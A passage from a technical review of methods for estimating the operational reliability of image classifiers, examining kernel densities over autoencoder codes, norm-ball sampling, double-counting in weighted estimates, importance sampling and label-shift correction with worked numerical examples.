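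These scores support fitting a density after training, but they are only weak evidence that the density is accurate enough to estimate cell probabilities. The distance compares overall statistics of two sets of images. Leaving a rare condition out of the density would barely change the distance, but could make a reliability estimate badly wrong.

Ghosh and colleagues also warn that, at the other extreme, a density with a spike on every code would reproduce the training images perfectly and generate nothing else. A kernel estimate approaches this as its bandwidth shrinks to zero. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2023), in *Matching Aggregate Posteriors in the Variational Autoencoder*, use a kernel estimate during training to push the overall distribution of codes towards the standard normal. They choose the kernel automatically and correct for its smoothing bias. As *CoVAE* describes, other groups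 pull the codes only weakly towards the standard normal to keep reconstructions good, then train a second, more powerful generative model on the codes.

Narrow clusters are especially hard for the kernel fit in the reliability model. In Kalinin's model, when the two classes are well separated, the ratio of their widths approaches the ratio of their frequencies, so a class with 5% of the data occupies a cluster about one nineteenth as wide as the common class's. A single bandwidth can suit at most one of the two clusters. If the bandwidth is three times a cluster's width, the fit lowers the density at the cluster's centre by a factor of about 3 in one dimension, or 10,000 if the cluster is equally narrow in all eight dimensions. The fit moves the missing probability to the surrounding latent cells, where few or no codes fall.

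### The weight and the failure rate describe different images

Even a perfect density over the codes would give correct weights for the latent cells but leave a gap in estimating their failure rates. Every image has one mean code, so the cells also divide up the pixel space, and a cell's probability is the total probability of the images that encode into it. The matching failure rate is the average over those images, weighted by how often each occurs.

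Dong and colleagues instead measure the failure rate on small random changes to one decoded image. Real images that share a code can differ in anything the code leaves out, such as the texture of the sand behind a pipe, and the decoder averages these differences away. Dong and colleagues say their decoded images preserve the essential features and blur the less important background, but a background that matters little to a person may still affect a neural network.

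The reported figures suggest that the two sets are far apart. For the underwater images, the reconstruction loss on test data is 0.003048. If that is the mean squared error per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error is about 0.055. An original image lies inside the norm ball around its decoded copy only if each of its 196,608 values differs from the copy's by no more than 0.06, the ball's size. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about 28% of the values would differ by more than that. So the norm ball almost certainly excludes the image it was built from.

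A made-up case shows what this can do to the estimate. Suppose a latent cell has a probability of 0.001, and 90% of its images show a pipe in clear water while 10% show the same pipe through drifting silt. The classifier fails on 0.1% of the clear images and 20% of the silty ones. The cell's true failure rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.0209$$

The decoded image shows a clean pipe, and the failure rate in the ball around it might be 0.001, which would make the cell's contribution to the weighted sum about 21 times too small. The contribution can also be too large, because a classifier trained on sharp photographs may do badly on blurred ones. To find out which error occurred, a tester would need labelled real images from that latent cell, and nearly all latent cells contain none.

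Placing the balls around the original images would help, because each ball would then contain at least one real input. Dong and colleagues informally describe the model this way in their conclusion, as a test set enlarged with new cases around the original data points. However, the balls would still cover only a tiny part of the images that share a latent cell.

Compression leaves the number of pixel cells to test unchanged, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. With 10³⁰⁷² cells in pixel space and about 8 × 10²⁶ in the latent space, an average latent cell for CIFAR-10 corresponds to roughly 10³⁰⁴⁵ pixel cells. Most of those contain only static and have practically no probability, but even a tiny fraction of 10³⁰⁴⁵ is far more than anyone could test. Dong and colleagues treat the balls around the decoded images as a sample of the full set of cells, but that sample consists entirely of smoothed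 images.

The balls can also overlap across much of the same region of pixel space, because the decoder returns nearly identical images for neighbouring codes. Failures in the overlap are then counted twice. The original weighted sum avoids this because its cells do not overlap.

### What a stretch does to density and to probability

A density over codes also depends on how the encoder arranges them in the latent space. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) examines this dependence in general, but a one-dimensional case is enough to show it.

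Suppose each demand has a brightness between 0 and 1. The density is 1.2 in the darker half of the scale and 0.8 in the brighter half, so their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. We then stretch the darker half to run from 0 to 0.8 and squeeze the brighter half into the range from 0.8 to 1. This changes the demands' positions on the scale but not the demands themselves.

| | Dark images, old scale | Dark images, new scale | Bright images, old scale | Bright images, new scale |
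|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Density | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Dark images had the higher density before the stretch and have the lower one after it. The probabilities stay the same, because each density falls by exactly the factor by which the width grows. For any smooth and reversible change of scale z = g(x), the rule is

$$f_Z(g(x)) = \frac{f_X(x)}{|g'(x)|}$$

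In several dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives replaces g′(x). It measures how much the change of coordinates expands volumes near x.

When the latent coordinates change, a cell keeps its probability only if its boundaries are transformed with them. A new grid of equal cells on the new scale has different cells with different probabilities. Two autoencoders trained on the same images will generally stretch them differently, so a latent cell of side 0.1 in one network has no counterpart in the other. The weighted sum would still be the same for both if each failure rate covered all the images in its latent cell. But when each failure rate covers only one small ball per code, the differences don't cancel, and the estimate depends on the autoencoder.

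A single decoder can stretch some parts of the latent space far more than others. In the two-class example above, Kalinin's formula for the best decoder implies that a latent cell of width 0.1 centred on 0 covers 44% of the distance between the two classes' typical images. A cell of the same width centred on 0.95 covers images that are nearly identical. In this idealised model, one ball can therefore represent the second cell but not the first.

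Le Lan and Dinh point out that, under weak assumptions, a reversible change of coordinates can turn any distribution into a uniform one. The density is then the same everywhere, although rare inputs are as rare as before. Dong and colleagues infer from their image experiments that the CIFAR-10 and underwater profiles are relatively flat. But a flat density over codes shows only that the encoder has spread the codes evenly, which need not mean that different kinds of image are equally common. The CIFAR-10 result could also come from the kernel estimate itself, which in sixteen dimensions gives nearly equal values at all the data points if each point's own kernel contributes most of the estimate there.

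### Odd and plain images with high densities

Several kinds of neural network can learn a density over the pixels directly, without an autoencoder, but these densities have often been unreliable for judging which inputs are normal. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that such networks can give higher densities to images from a different dataset than to their own training data. In a standard example, which Le Lan and Dinh also cite, the densities from a network trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles fail to identify photographs of house numbers as unusual.

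Le Lan and Dinh show that even a perfect density would not solve the problem, which researchers first suspected came from the networks learning the wrong density. A change of coordinates can reorder the densities arbitrarily. Le Lan and Dinh construct cases in which changing just one dimension of the input gives every point whatever density an adversary chooses.

Geometry alone can also put the highest density where points almost never fall. A standard normal distribution in sixteen dimensions is densest at its centre. Typical points lie about 4 units away, where the density is about 3,000 times lower. Only about 1 point in 16 million falls within 1 unit of the centre, because that region has so little volume. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed judging images by whether their density is close to the average for the data, instead of whether it is high. Le Lan and Dinh object that this test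 also depends on the coordinates, because every image passes after the change of coordinates that makes the distribution uniform.

For a grid of equal pixel cells, the high densities may be correct. If the density hardly changes across a cell, a cell around a blank image with a very high density is more probable than a cell around any one photograph. Photographs can still make up nearly all demands because they occupy vastly more cells. It is therefore a mistake to take a high density at one image to mean that images of that kind are common.

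*Normalizing flows* fail in the same way, although they compute density without approximation. A flow is a neural network that turns an image into a code of the same length through exactly reversible steps, so the rule for a change of coordinates gives the image's density under the model. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) cites work in which pasting a grey patch into an image raised its density under a flow.

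Diffusion models produce better pictures, and Karczewski and colleagues looked for the images with the highest density under them. They changed the sampling procedure to steer towards high density from a chosen noise level onwards. This produced blank images when the steering began at a high noise level, images like cartoon drawings at a moderate level, and blurred photographs at a low level. The training data contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, they compared these images with 512 ordinary samples at each noise level, and none of the ordinary samples had a higher density.

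They then blurred real photographs of faces at six strengths, with 192 pictures for each strength and for the unblurred set. Blurring always raised the density, and stronger blurring raised it more. Pictures with less information, as measured by the size of the compressed image file, had higher density, with a correlation of 97% across all 1,344 pictures. Faulty arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, because two ways of calculating the density under the same CIFAR-10 model had a correlation above 0.99.

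So diffusion models do no better than flows in this respect, even though they generate more convincing images. Ordinary sampling from the model almost never produces the blank or cartoon-like images, which fits the geometric explanation. Karczewski and colleagues found a similar effect in latent diffusion models, which work on an autoencoder's codes. Therefore, even if a diffusion model replaced the kernel fit, the density at a single code would not be a safe measure of how common an image is.

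A pixel-space density has one advantage over the latent procedure, which is that its weights and the failure rates could refer to the same cells. But cell probabilities are much harder to compute from the density in pixel space. Suppose the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image carry independent sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 around a scene at the centre of a cell of side 0.1. Between the centre and a corner, the density falls by a factor of about 10¹⁶⁶⁷⁷. Multiplying the density at the centre by the cell's volume would therefore be very inaccurate, and the analyst would have to integrate the density over the cell in all 3,072 dimensions.

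## Choosing and weighting the cells that are tested

Dong and colleagues needed 0.43 seconds to estimate the failure rate inside one norm ball for MNIST. The latent grid for MNIST has about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ cells, so testing one ball per cell would take about 2.3 million years at that speed. A tester can therefore test only a tiny fraction of the cells, and the correct weight for each one depends on how the tester picked it. The 2021 and 2022 versions of the reliability model use different methods to pick cells.

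### Testing the most probable cells

In the 2021 version, Zhao and colleagues rank the latent cells by estimated probability and test the top k. Ideally, k is large enough for the tested cells to hold 99% of the probability. They assign the untested cells either an average failure rate or the most cautious value, 1.

| Images | Cells tested | Failure probability per demand | Average cell failure rate |
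|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 170,000 | 0.0365 | 0.1066 |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 0.2344 | 0.2381 |

For a given number of tests, this ranking leaves the least estimated probability untested. Zhao and colleagues do not report how much probability their tested cells held, but the limit on the largest cell probability gives a rough idea. If the codes followed a standard normal distribution, the 170,000 MNIST cells would hold at most

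$$170{,}000 \times 6.4 \times 10^{-12} \approx 10^{-6}$$

of the probability. The 23,000 CIFAR-10 cells, which have sides of 0.125 in sixteen dimensions, would hold at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

A more peaked density would raise both figures, but the bandwidth limits how peaked a kernel estimate can be. With a Gaussian kernel, the tested cells could hold 99% of the estimated probability only if the bandwidth were below about 0.18 for MNIST and 0.093 for CIFAR-10. For codes with standard deviation 1, the rule of thumb gives bandwidths of 0.37 for MNIST and 0.54 for CIFAR-10.

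Under a standard normal distribution, the cells with the highest density would all lie close to the centre, where the density hardly changes. It would vary by about 7% across the tested MNIST cells and 3% across the CIFAR-10 cells, so weighting could not change the average failure rate by more than that. The reported weighted and unweighted averages for CIFAR-10 differ by 1.6%, which is what we would expect if all the tested cells sat on top of one peak, so their closeness is not evidence that the whole profile is flat. The two MNIST averages differ by a factor of almost 3, so the estimated density across those cells must be far more uneven than a standard normal, and the cells may have held much more than a millionth of the probability.

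A tester can measure the covered share by encoding fresh field images and counting how many land in tested cells. If none of 10,000 independent images do, the share is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. The images have to be fresh because the ranking favours cells whose probabilities are overestimated. Suppose a million cells are equally likely and a log of 1,000 demands reaches about 1,000 of them. Judging by the counts, those cells hold all the probability, but their true share is about 0.1%.

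### What the untested cells do to the estimate

Let C be the share of probability in the tested cells, r their weighted failure rate, and u the failure rate that the tester assigns to all the others. The estimate is then

$$\lambda = C\,r + (1-C)\,u$$

With u = 1, the result depends almost entirely on the covered share. The table uses r = 0.0365, the published MNIST figure, as the failure rate of the tested cells.

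| Covered share | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.046 |
| 90% | 0.133 |
| 50% | 0.518 |
| 0.0001% | 0.999999 |

If untested cells are assigned a failure rate of 1, even a perfect classifier gets an estimate of 1 − C, where C is the total probability of the tested cells. Testing cells that hold 99% of the probability therefore cannot support a claim below 0.01. The published estimate of 0.0365 can include a failure rate of 1 for the untested cells only if the tested cells held at least 96.35% of the probability. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues must have given the untested cells a lower failure rate or left them out.

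Using an average for the untested cells avoids the high floor but can underestimate failures. In the road-sign example, the daytime fleet's true failure probability is 0.00149. If the tester covers only daylight images, which are 99% of the fleet's demands, setting u to 1 gives 0.01099, about seven times the true value. Setting u to the daylight average gives 0.001, about a third too low. The top-k rule makes an underestimate likely whenever a model does worse in rare conditions, because the rule leaves those conditions untested.

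The tester could instead estimate u from labelled field images that fall outside the tested cells. With 200 night images, the estimate of u would have a standard error of about 0.015. Night images make up only 1% of demands, so this would add an error of about 0.00015 to the total.

### Drawing norm balls at random

The 2022 version replaces the ranking with a random sample. Each norm ball around a decoded image has a weight w_i, its estimated probability under the profile. Dong and colleagues draw k of these balls at random, with replacement, and estimate the failure rate λ_i of each one. Their estimate is the weighted average

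$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

Failure rates differ widely between balls. In Dong and colleagues' examples, the rate is 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ for one MNIST image and 0.4177 for one CIFAR-10 image. Plain random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ altered copies of the MNIST image to find a single failure. Dong and colleagues instead use *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. About a tenth of the inputs pass each stage, and multiplying the fractions that pass gives the failure rate.

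They applied the method to networks with ordinary training and with *adversarial training*, which replaces the training images with versions altered to make the network fail. They drew 70,000 balls for MNIST and 25,000 for CIFAR-10.

| Images | Training | Error rate on test images | Weighted estimate of failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 0.0235 | 0.000474 |
| MNIST | adversarial | 0.0212 | 0.000177 |
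| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

Adversarial training nearly doubled the CIFAR-10 network's error rate on test images but cut its estimated failure probability by more than two-thirds, because the network became much more stable under small changes. Adversarial training also improved the estimate for the underwater robot.

The result was different for a wheeled ground robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training lowered its mean average precision on test images, a detection score on which 1 is perfect, from 0.99 to 0.80 overall and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues warn from this case that adversarial training can harm reliability if the network loses too much accuracy on unaltered images.

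The MNIST estimates are surprisingly low. For the network with ordinary training, the weighted estimate is about a fiftieth of the error rate on test images. It is also 77 times lower than the 2021 estimate for MNIST, although differences in the networks or the norm balls could explain some of that gap.

### Counting the profile twice

The model assumes that the dataset follows the operational profile. If it does, a kind of image that makes up 10% of demands also accounts for about 10% of the norm balls. A random draw from the balls therefore already reflects how often each kind of image occurs, and weighting the drawn balls by density counts the profile a second time.

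Let f(x) be the density of the profile at code x and λ(x) the failure rate of the ball there. With many data points, many draws and an accurate density estimate, the weighted average approaches

$$\frac{\int \lambda(x)\, f(x)^2\, dx}{\int f(x)^2\, dx} \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \int \lambda(x)\, f(x)\, dx$$

A case with two regions shows the size of the error. Region A has probability 0.9, volume 10 and failure rate 0.1, so its density is 0.09. Region B has probability 0.1, volume 0.1 and failure rate 0, so its density is 1. The true failure probability is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Of 1,000 balls drawn from representative data, about 900 come from A and 100 from B. Their plain average is 0.09, which is correct. The weighted average is

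$$\frac{900 \times 0.09 \times 0.1}{900 \times 0.09 + 100 \times 1} = \frac{8.1}{181} \approx 0.045$$

or half the true value. If all the failures were in B instead, with the same failure rate of 0.1, the true value would be 0.01 and the weighted average about 0.055.

In general, the error equals the covariance between failure rate and density across demands, divided by the average density. The estimate is too low if failures are concentrated in sparse regions and too high if they are concentrated in dense ones. Changing the encoder can also change the error, even if use stays the same. If a different encoder compressed region B to a tenth of its volume, the weighted average in the first case would fall from 0.045 to 0.0075.

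In many dimensions, double counting leaves very little weight for unusual inputs. If the codes follow a standard normal distribution, squaring the density shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of √2 in every direction. The half of demands farthest from the centre would then get much less than the 50% of the weight it should have.

| Dimensions | Weight on the outer half of demands |
|---|---|
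| 2 | 25% |
| 8 | 6.5% |
| 16 | 1.5% |

In eight dimensions, the outermost 1% of demands would get about 0.0003% of the weight. If a model failed on 2% of the outer half of demands and never on the inner half, its true failure probability would be 0.01, but the weighted estimate would be 0.0013.

### Two explanations for the low MNIST estimate

Dong and colleagues also calculated the average failure rate of the MNIST balls with equal weights, and it was much higher than the weighted estimate. They attribute the gap to a very "unbalanced" operational profile, and cite the unsteady variance and loose confidence bound as further signs of this imbalance.

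The weights must be very uneven. For the MNIST network with ordinary training, the equal-weight average was higher than the test error of 0.0235, so weighting reduced the average by a factor of at least 50. The balls where the failures occur must therefore have, on average, less than a fiftieth of the typical weight.

If the balls come from representative data, their equal-weight average already estimates the failure probability per demand, however uneven the profile is, so an uneven profile alone does not explain the gap. The plain average over test points, which Zhao and colleagues call "naive", is the right average for such data. Under the model's own assumption, the better MNIST estimate is therefore the figure above 0.0235, and 0.000474 is far too low.

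Differences between digits could produce weights this uneven. The digit 1 makes up about 11% of MNIST. If its codes were spread half as widely as those of the other digits in each of the eight directions, their density per image would be 256 times higher. Double counting would then give the digit 1 about 97% of the weight, and the estimate would mostly measure how well the network performs on that digit.

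For CIFAR-10, the double counting probably caused less error. With the rule-of-thumb bandwidth in sixteen dimensions, the kernel estimate would give nearly all the images the same weight. The weighted average would then be close to the plain average, which is correct for representative data.

Dong and colleagues checked their estimate against a more direct method once, on a medical decision tree with eleven inputs that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. Their estimate agreed with one from 100,000 plain random samples. This is some evidence that the failure rates inside the balls are accurate. It is weaker evidence for the weights, because double counting causes no error when failure rates are unrelated to density.

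### A confidence bound around the wrong value

Dong and colleagues estimate the variance of their weighted average as

$$\frac{1}{k-1}\left(\frac{\sum w_i \lambda_i^2}{\sum w_i} - \hat{\lambda}^2\right)$$

Both formulas come from *Data Reduction and Error Analysis for the Physical Sciences*, a textbook by Bevington and Robinson, where the weights have a different meaning. In one example, a student measures the voltage of a battery 40 times, then improves the equipment and measures it 10 more times with 2.5 times less spread. Each later measurement gets 2.5² = 6.25 times the weight of an earlier one. All 50 measurements are of the same voltage, and the weights reflect how precise each one is. The norm balls, however, have different failure rates, and their weights are meant to reflect how often each ball occurs in use.

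The variance formula does not carry over to this second meaning. A suitable one comes from *importance sampling*, a method of drawing from one distribution to estimate an average over another. As Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, shows, the variance of a weighted average of this kind depends on the squares of the weights. An estimate of it is

$$\frac{\sum w_i^2\,(\lambda_i-\hat{\lambda})^2}{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}$$

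For the 1,000 balls from regions A and B, Dong and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of 0.0016, and the importance-sampling formula gives 0.0026. Neither includes the error from double counting. The published method's 97.5% upper bound would be about 0.048, although the true failure probability is 0.09. Drawing more balls would move the bound closer to 0.045.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that building the set of norm balls from the data can introduce bias, and suggest checking and rebuilding the set if necessary. They also leave out the uncertainty in each ball's weight and failure rate, arguing that this is reasonable when both estimators are fairly reliable and the number of balls drawn is much smaller than the number available. But for MNIST they drew 70,000 balls, as many as there are images in the dataset.

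### The weight that corrects for the choice

Suppose the tester draws codes from a distribution with density q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral gives

$$\int \lambda(x)\, f(x)\, dx = \int \lambda(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{q(x)}\; q(x)\, dx$$

The right-hand side is the average of λ(x) × f(x)/q(x) over draws from q, so the correct weight is the profile density divided by the sampling density.

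If the balls come from representative data, q equals f and every weight is 1. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) uses the same fact to estimate a network's accuracy from labelled operational inputs. Under simple random sampling, the unweighted share of correct predictions is an unbiased estimate of that accuracy.

The published weighting would be right if the tester picked cells with equal chance from a grid covering the whole space, because q would then be constant and the weight would be proportional to the cell's probability. Dong and colleagues describe their population this way, as non-overlapping norm balls that cover the whole input space. A summary in *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES* (Zhao, 2021) likewise describes a sample from a population of cells, with each cell weighted by its probability. But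 the procedure draws from balls placed around the data, and these balls are much more numerous where demands are common.

The chance that a cell appears in the dataset links the two cases. A cell with probability p_i contains at least one of n independent data points with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)ⁿ. If the tester tests every occupied cell once and adds up the weighted failure rates, the right weight is p_i / (1 − (1 − p_i)ⁿ). For n = 60,000, the weights are as follows.

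| Cell probability | Chance of containing data | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | almost 1 | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.45 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻¹² | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

A cell with probability 10⁻¹² needs a weight of about 1/60,000 because it also represents the many similar cells that contain no data. Weighting by probability alone would give a cell with probability 10⁻³ a billion times as much weight as this one, when the correct ratio is 60. The published weights suit cells so coarse that practically all of them contain data. Tunctürk and colleagues have only two such cells and test both, so they can safely weight each by its probability.

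Drawing evenly from a fine grid would be correct but wasteful. Owen measures the waste with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as precise:

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

Suppose the codes are standard normal and the grid runs from −3 to 3 on every axis. In eight dimensions, 70,000 evenly drawn cells are equivalent to about 1,040 equally weighted ones, and in sixteen dimensions, 25,000 are equivalent to fewer than six. The equivalent numbers are so much smaller because nearly all the draws land where demands almost never occur.

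Weighting alone cannot correct for the cells that the top-k method leaves out. The formula for q requires every code with a positive density under the profile to have some chance of selection, unless its failure rate is zero. The top-k method never selects cells below the cut-off, so the tester has to estimate or assume their contribution separately.

### Testing some inputs more often on purpose

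Drawing tests in proportion to use is not always the most efficient choice. *DeepSample* (2024), which compares sampling methods for testing neural networks, cites the objection that when tests imitate use, much of the labelling effort goes to inputs that an accurate network gets right. A tester can instead favour inputs that seem likely to fail, then weight the results to correct for this.

In the second fleet of the road-sign example, night images are 20% of demands, and the true failure probability is 0.0108. A tester who labels 1,000 images drawn in proportion to use gets a standard error of 0.0033. The most efficient split is about 633 night images and 367 daylight images. Each night image then has weight 0.20/0.633 ≈ 0.32 and each daylight image 0.80/0.367 ≈ 2.18, and the standard error falls to 0.0022. Testing in proportion to use would take about 2,250 images to reach the same standard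 error.

The same split would be a bad choice for the daytime fleet. Night images are only 1% of its demands, so most of the uncertainty comes from daylight images. The standard error would be 0.0016, compared with 0.0012 for sampling in proportion to use.

These weights are easier to calculate when the tester selects from a pool of representative images. Under the profile, each of the n images has the same weight, 1/n. If the tester draws image i with probability q_i, the correct weight is

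$$\frac{1/n}{q_i}$$

The tester sets q_i, so this weight requires no density estimate. It works for norm balls as well as single images, because the tester can replace the right or wrong answer with the ball's failure rate. A kernel density may still help the tester decide which balls to test, but errors in the density would then make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

The correction matters whenever an input's chance of being selected is related to its chance of causing a failure. Guerriero and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that picks images in proportion to the classifier's confidence. Classifiers usually make fewer mistakes when they are confident, so the raw error rate in such a sample would be too low.

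A poor choice of sampling probabilities can make the estimate very unstable. In one of Owen's examples, a software project has ten tasks of random length, and the goal is to estimate the small probability that it takes more than 70 days. Making every task four times longer on average produced many late projects in simulation. But after weighting, the 10,000 simulations had an effective sample size of only about 4.9, and a single one had 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the planned finishing date worked much better. With 200,000 simulations, the effective sample size was about 7,470, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with ordinary sampling.

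Testers can limit the weights by drawing a fixed share α of the tests from the profile itself and the rest from wherever failures seem likely. No weight can then exceed 1/α. For example, if a tester draws a tenth of the norm balls at random from representative data and the rest from suspected trouble spots, no ball has a weight above 10.

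## When the data do not represent use in the field

Counting, kernel estimation and the latent-space procedure all treat the dataset as a sample from the operational profile. Dong and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold in practice. Developers often collect training data before they know how people will use the system, and they balance the classes so that the model learns every class well. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each of its ten classes, so its class frequencies do not indicate how often a frog or a truck would appear in front of a camera.

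Filtering can also make the data differ from what the system meets in use. For the underwater robot, Dong and colleagues removed images with more than one label before estimating the distance between classes. In use, a pipe and an oil barrel can easily appear in the same image, but a profile estimated from the filtered images would give such scenes almost no weight.

Logs from the system itself can be unrepresentative too. Zhao notes that deployment records may contain few examples of important tasks, and that the feedback users leave is selective. Suppose a billing assistant's log includes only the conversations that customers rate, and customers rate 10% of disputes but 1% of simple questions. If disputes are 5% of all conversations, they make up 34% of the log. An analyst could recover the true proportions by dividing each count by its rating rate, but the log does not contain those rates.

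### Reweighting by class frequency

Take a classifier with an error rate of 0.01 on a common class and 0.10 on a rare one. On a test set with equal numbers of both, its error rate is

$$0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.055$$

If the common class makes up 95% of demands in the field, the failure probability per demand is

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.0145$$

The balanced test set overstates it almost fourfold. If the rare class were the easier one, the balanced set would understate it.

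The correction gives each test image a weight equal to its class's share in the field divided by its share in the dataset. Here the weights are 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for the common class and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for the rare one. Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, and the effective sample size measures roughly how much. For 500 images of each class it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{500 \times 1.9^2 + 500 \times 0.1^2} \approx 552$$

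This figure depends only on the weights, and here it slightly understates the precision of the weighted estimate. The estimate's standard error is 0.0043, about what 780 images drawn directly from the field would give. The images with large weights come from the class with few errors, so their results vary less.

As with the road-sign cells, class weights work only if the mixture of images within each class is the same in the field as in the dataset. Suppose the common class's error rate of 0.01 is an average of 0.005 in dry weather and 0.03 in rain, and 20% of the dataset's images show rain. If 60% of the field images show rain, the error rate for that class rises to 0.02 and the true failure probability is 0.024, but the class weights still give 0.0145.

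### Finding the class frequencies without labels

Field images seldom come with labels, so the analyst may not know that the rare class has a share of 5%. Counting the classifier's own answers is slightly wrong because some of the answers are. In the example, the classifier assigns

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.0545$$

of the field images to the rare class. The analyst knows both error rates from the labelled test set and can solve for the true share:

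$$\frac{0.0545 - 0.01}{0.90 - 0.01} = 0.05$$

With more classes, the same calculation inverts the *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) describes the assumption behind it, known as *label shift*, that the class frequencies may change while the distribution of images within each class stays the same.

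The calculation is fragile when a class is very rare. Suppose its true share is 0.1%, and bad weather raises the false-alarm rate on the common class from 0.01 to 0.02. The classifier then assigns 2.1% of images to the rare class. An analyst who uses the old rate of 0.01 would estimate a share of 1.2%, twelve times the true share.

Another method, expectation-maximization, uses the classifier's probabilities as well as its final answers. It starts with an initial estimate of the class frequencies, adjusts the probabilities for each field image to fit that estimate, averages them to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies settle. Zhang (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, reports that this approach, with well-calibrated probabilities, had significantly outperformed confusion-matrix methods in earlier work. Zhang's own method, which updates the class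 frequencies one image at a time, did better still on MNIST and CIFAR-10. All these methods assume label shift, so none would detect the extra rain.

### Estimating the ratio of field to dataset density

To correct for rain as well as class, the analyst has to weight each image instead of each class. The correct weight for an image x is f(x)/q(x), where f is the density of the profile and q is the density of the dataset. This is the same rule as for deliberately chosen cells, except that the analyst has to estimate q because nobody designed it.

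An obvious method is to fit one kernel density to unlabelled field images and another to the dataset, then divide the first by the second to get a weight. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) points out that this amplifies errors, especially where the dataset's density is near zero. If the true densities are 0.010 in the field and 0.002 in the dataset, the weight should be 5, but an error of 0.001 in the dataset's density changes it to 10 or 3.3.

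Several methods avoid the division by estimating the ratio directly. A common one trains a second classifier to distinguish field images from dataset images. If the analyst pools n_F field images with n_D dataset images, and c(x) is the probability that an image at x came from the field, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{f(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{n_D}{n_F} \times \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

With equal numbers of both, an image with c = 0.5 gets a weight of 1 and an image with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 4.

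When c is close to 1, a small error in c causes a large error in the weight. *KMM-CP* (2026) proves that a classifier with a small error can produce very inaccurate weights where the dataset has few examples. For example, if the true probability is 0.99, the weight should be 99. A classifier that returns 0.9999 is off by less than 0.01, but the weight becomes 9,999. If the other 999 images in the dataset have weights of about 1, this image gets 91% of the total weight.

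In *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026) tested three ratio estimates on a network that recognises places such as streets and train stations from ten-second recordings. They treated 1,620 recordings as the field data and pretended that only a chosen subset had labels. They then weighted the subset's results by the estimated ratios and compared the weighted accuracy with the accuracy on all 1,620. They repeated this 500 times for each subset size and each way of choosing the subset.

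| How the subset was chosen | Result of weighting |
|---|---|
| Recordings as different from each other as possible | All three estimates improved the accuracy figure; the classifier-based ratio did best |
| Typical members of clusters | The classifier-based ratio overestimated accuracy; kernel and nearest-neighbour ratios worked well |
| Recordings on which the network was least confident | None of the three corrected the bias |

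The last row probably reflects missing data. A small subset of the least confident recordings contains no confident ones, and weights can't create them.

The kernel method worked only after Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues reduced each recording from 100 numbers to eight, because the estimates were unstable in the larger space. Their nearest-neighbour method sets the weight equal to a ratio of average distances, but density in d dimensions falls with the d-th power of distance. If the recordings vary in ten directions, a distance ratio of 1.2 should give a weight of about 6 rather than 1.2. This may be why they found that the method made only modest corrections.

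### Where the ratio fails

Even an exactly correct ratio can leave the analyst with almost no usable data. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, show that N weighted draws have an effective sample size of about N/ρ, where ρ is the average squared weight once the weights have been scaled to average 1. They also give a formula for ρ when both distributions are normal. If the two have the same spread but their means differ by half a standard deviation in every direction, it reduces to

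$$\rho = e^{d/4}$$

In any single direction, this shift is hard to see on a graph. The table shows its effect on a dataset of 60,000 images.

| Dimensions | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 2 | 36,000 |
| 8 | 8,100 |
| 16 | 1,100 |
| 26 | 90 |
| 50 | about 1 |

In 50 dimensions, N/ρ is below 1, which means that a few images hold nearly all the weight.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, use a less demanding criterion and find that the required sample size is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the dataset's distribution from the profile. For the same shift in d dimensions, D is d/8. This requires about 7 samples in sixteen dimensions and about 4 × 10⁴² in the 784 dimensions of MNIST's pixels.

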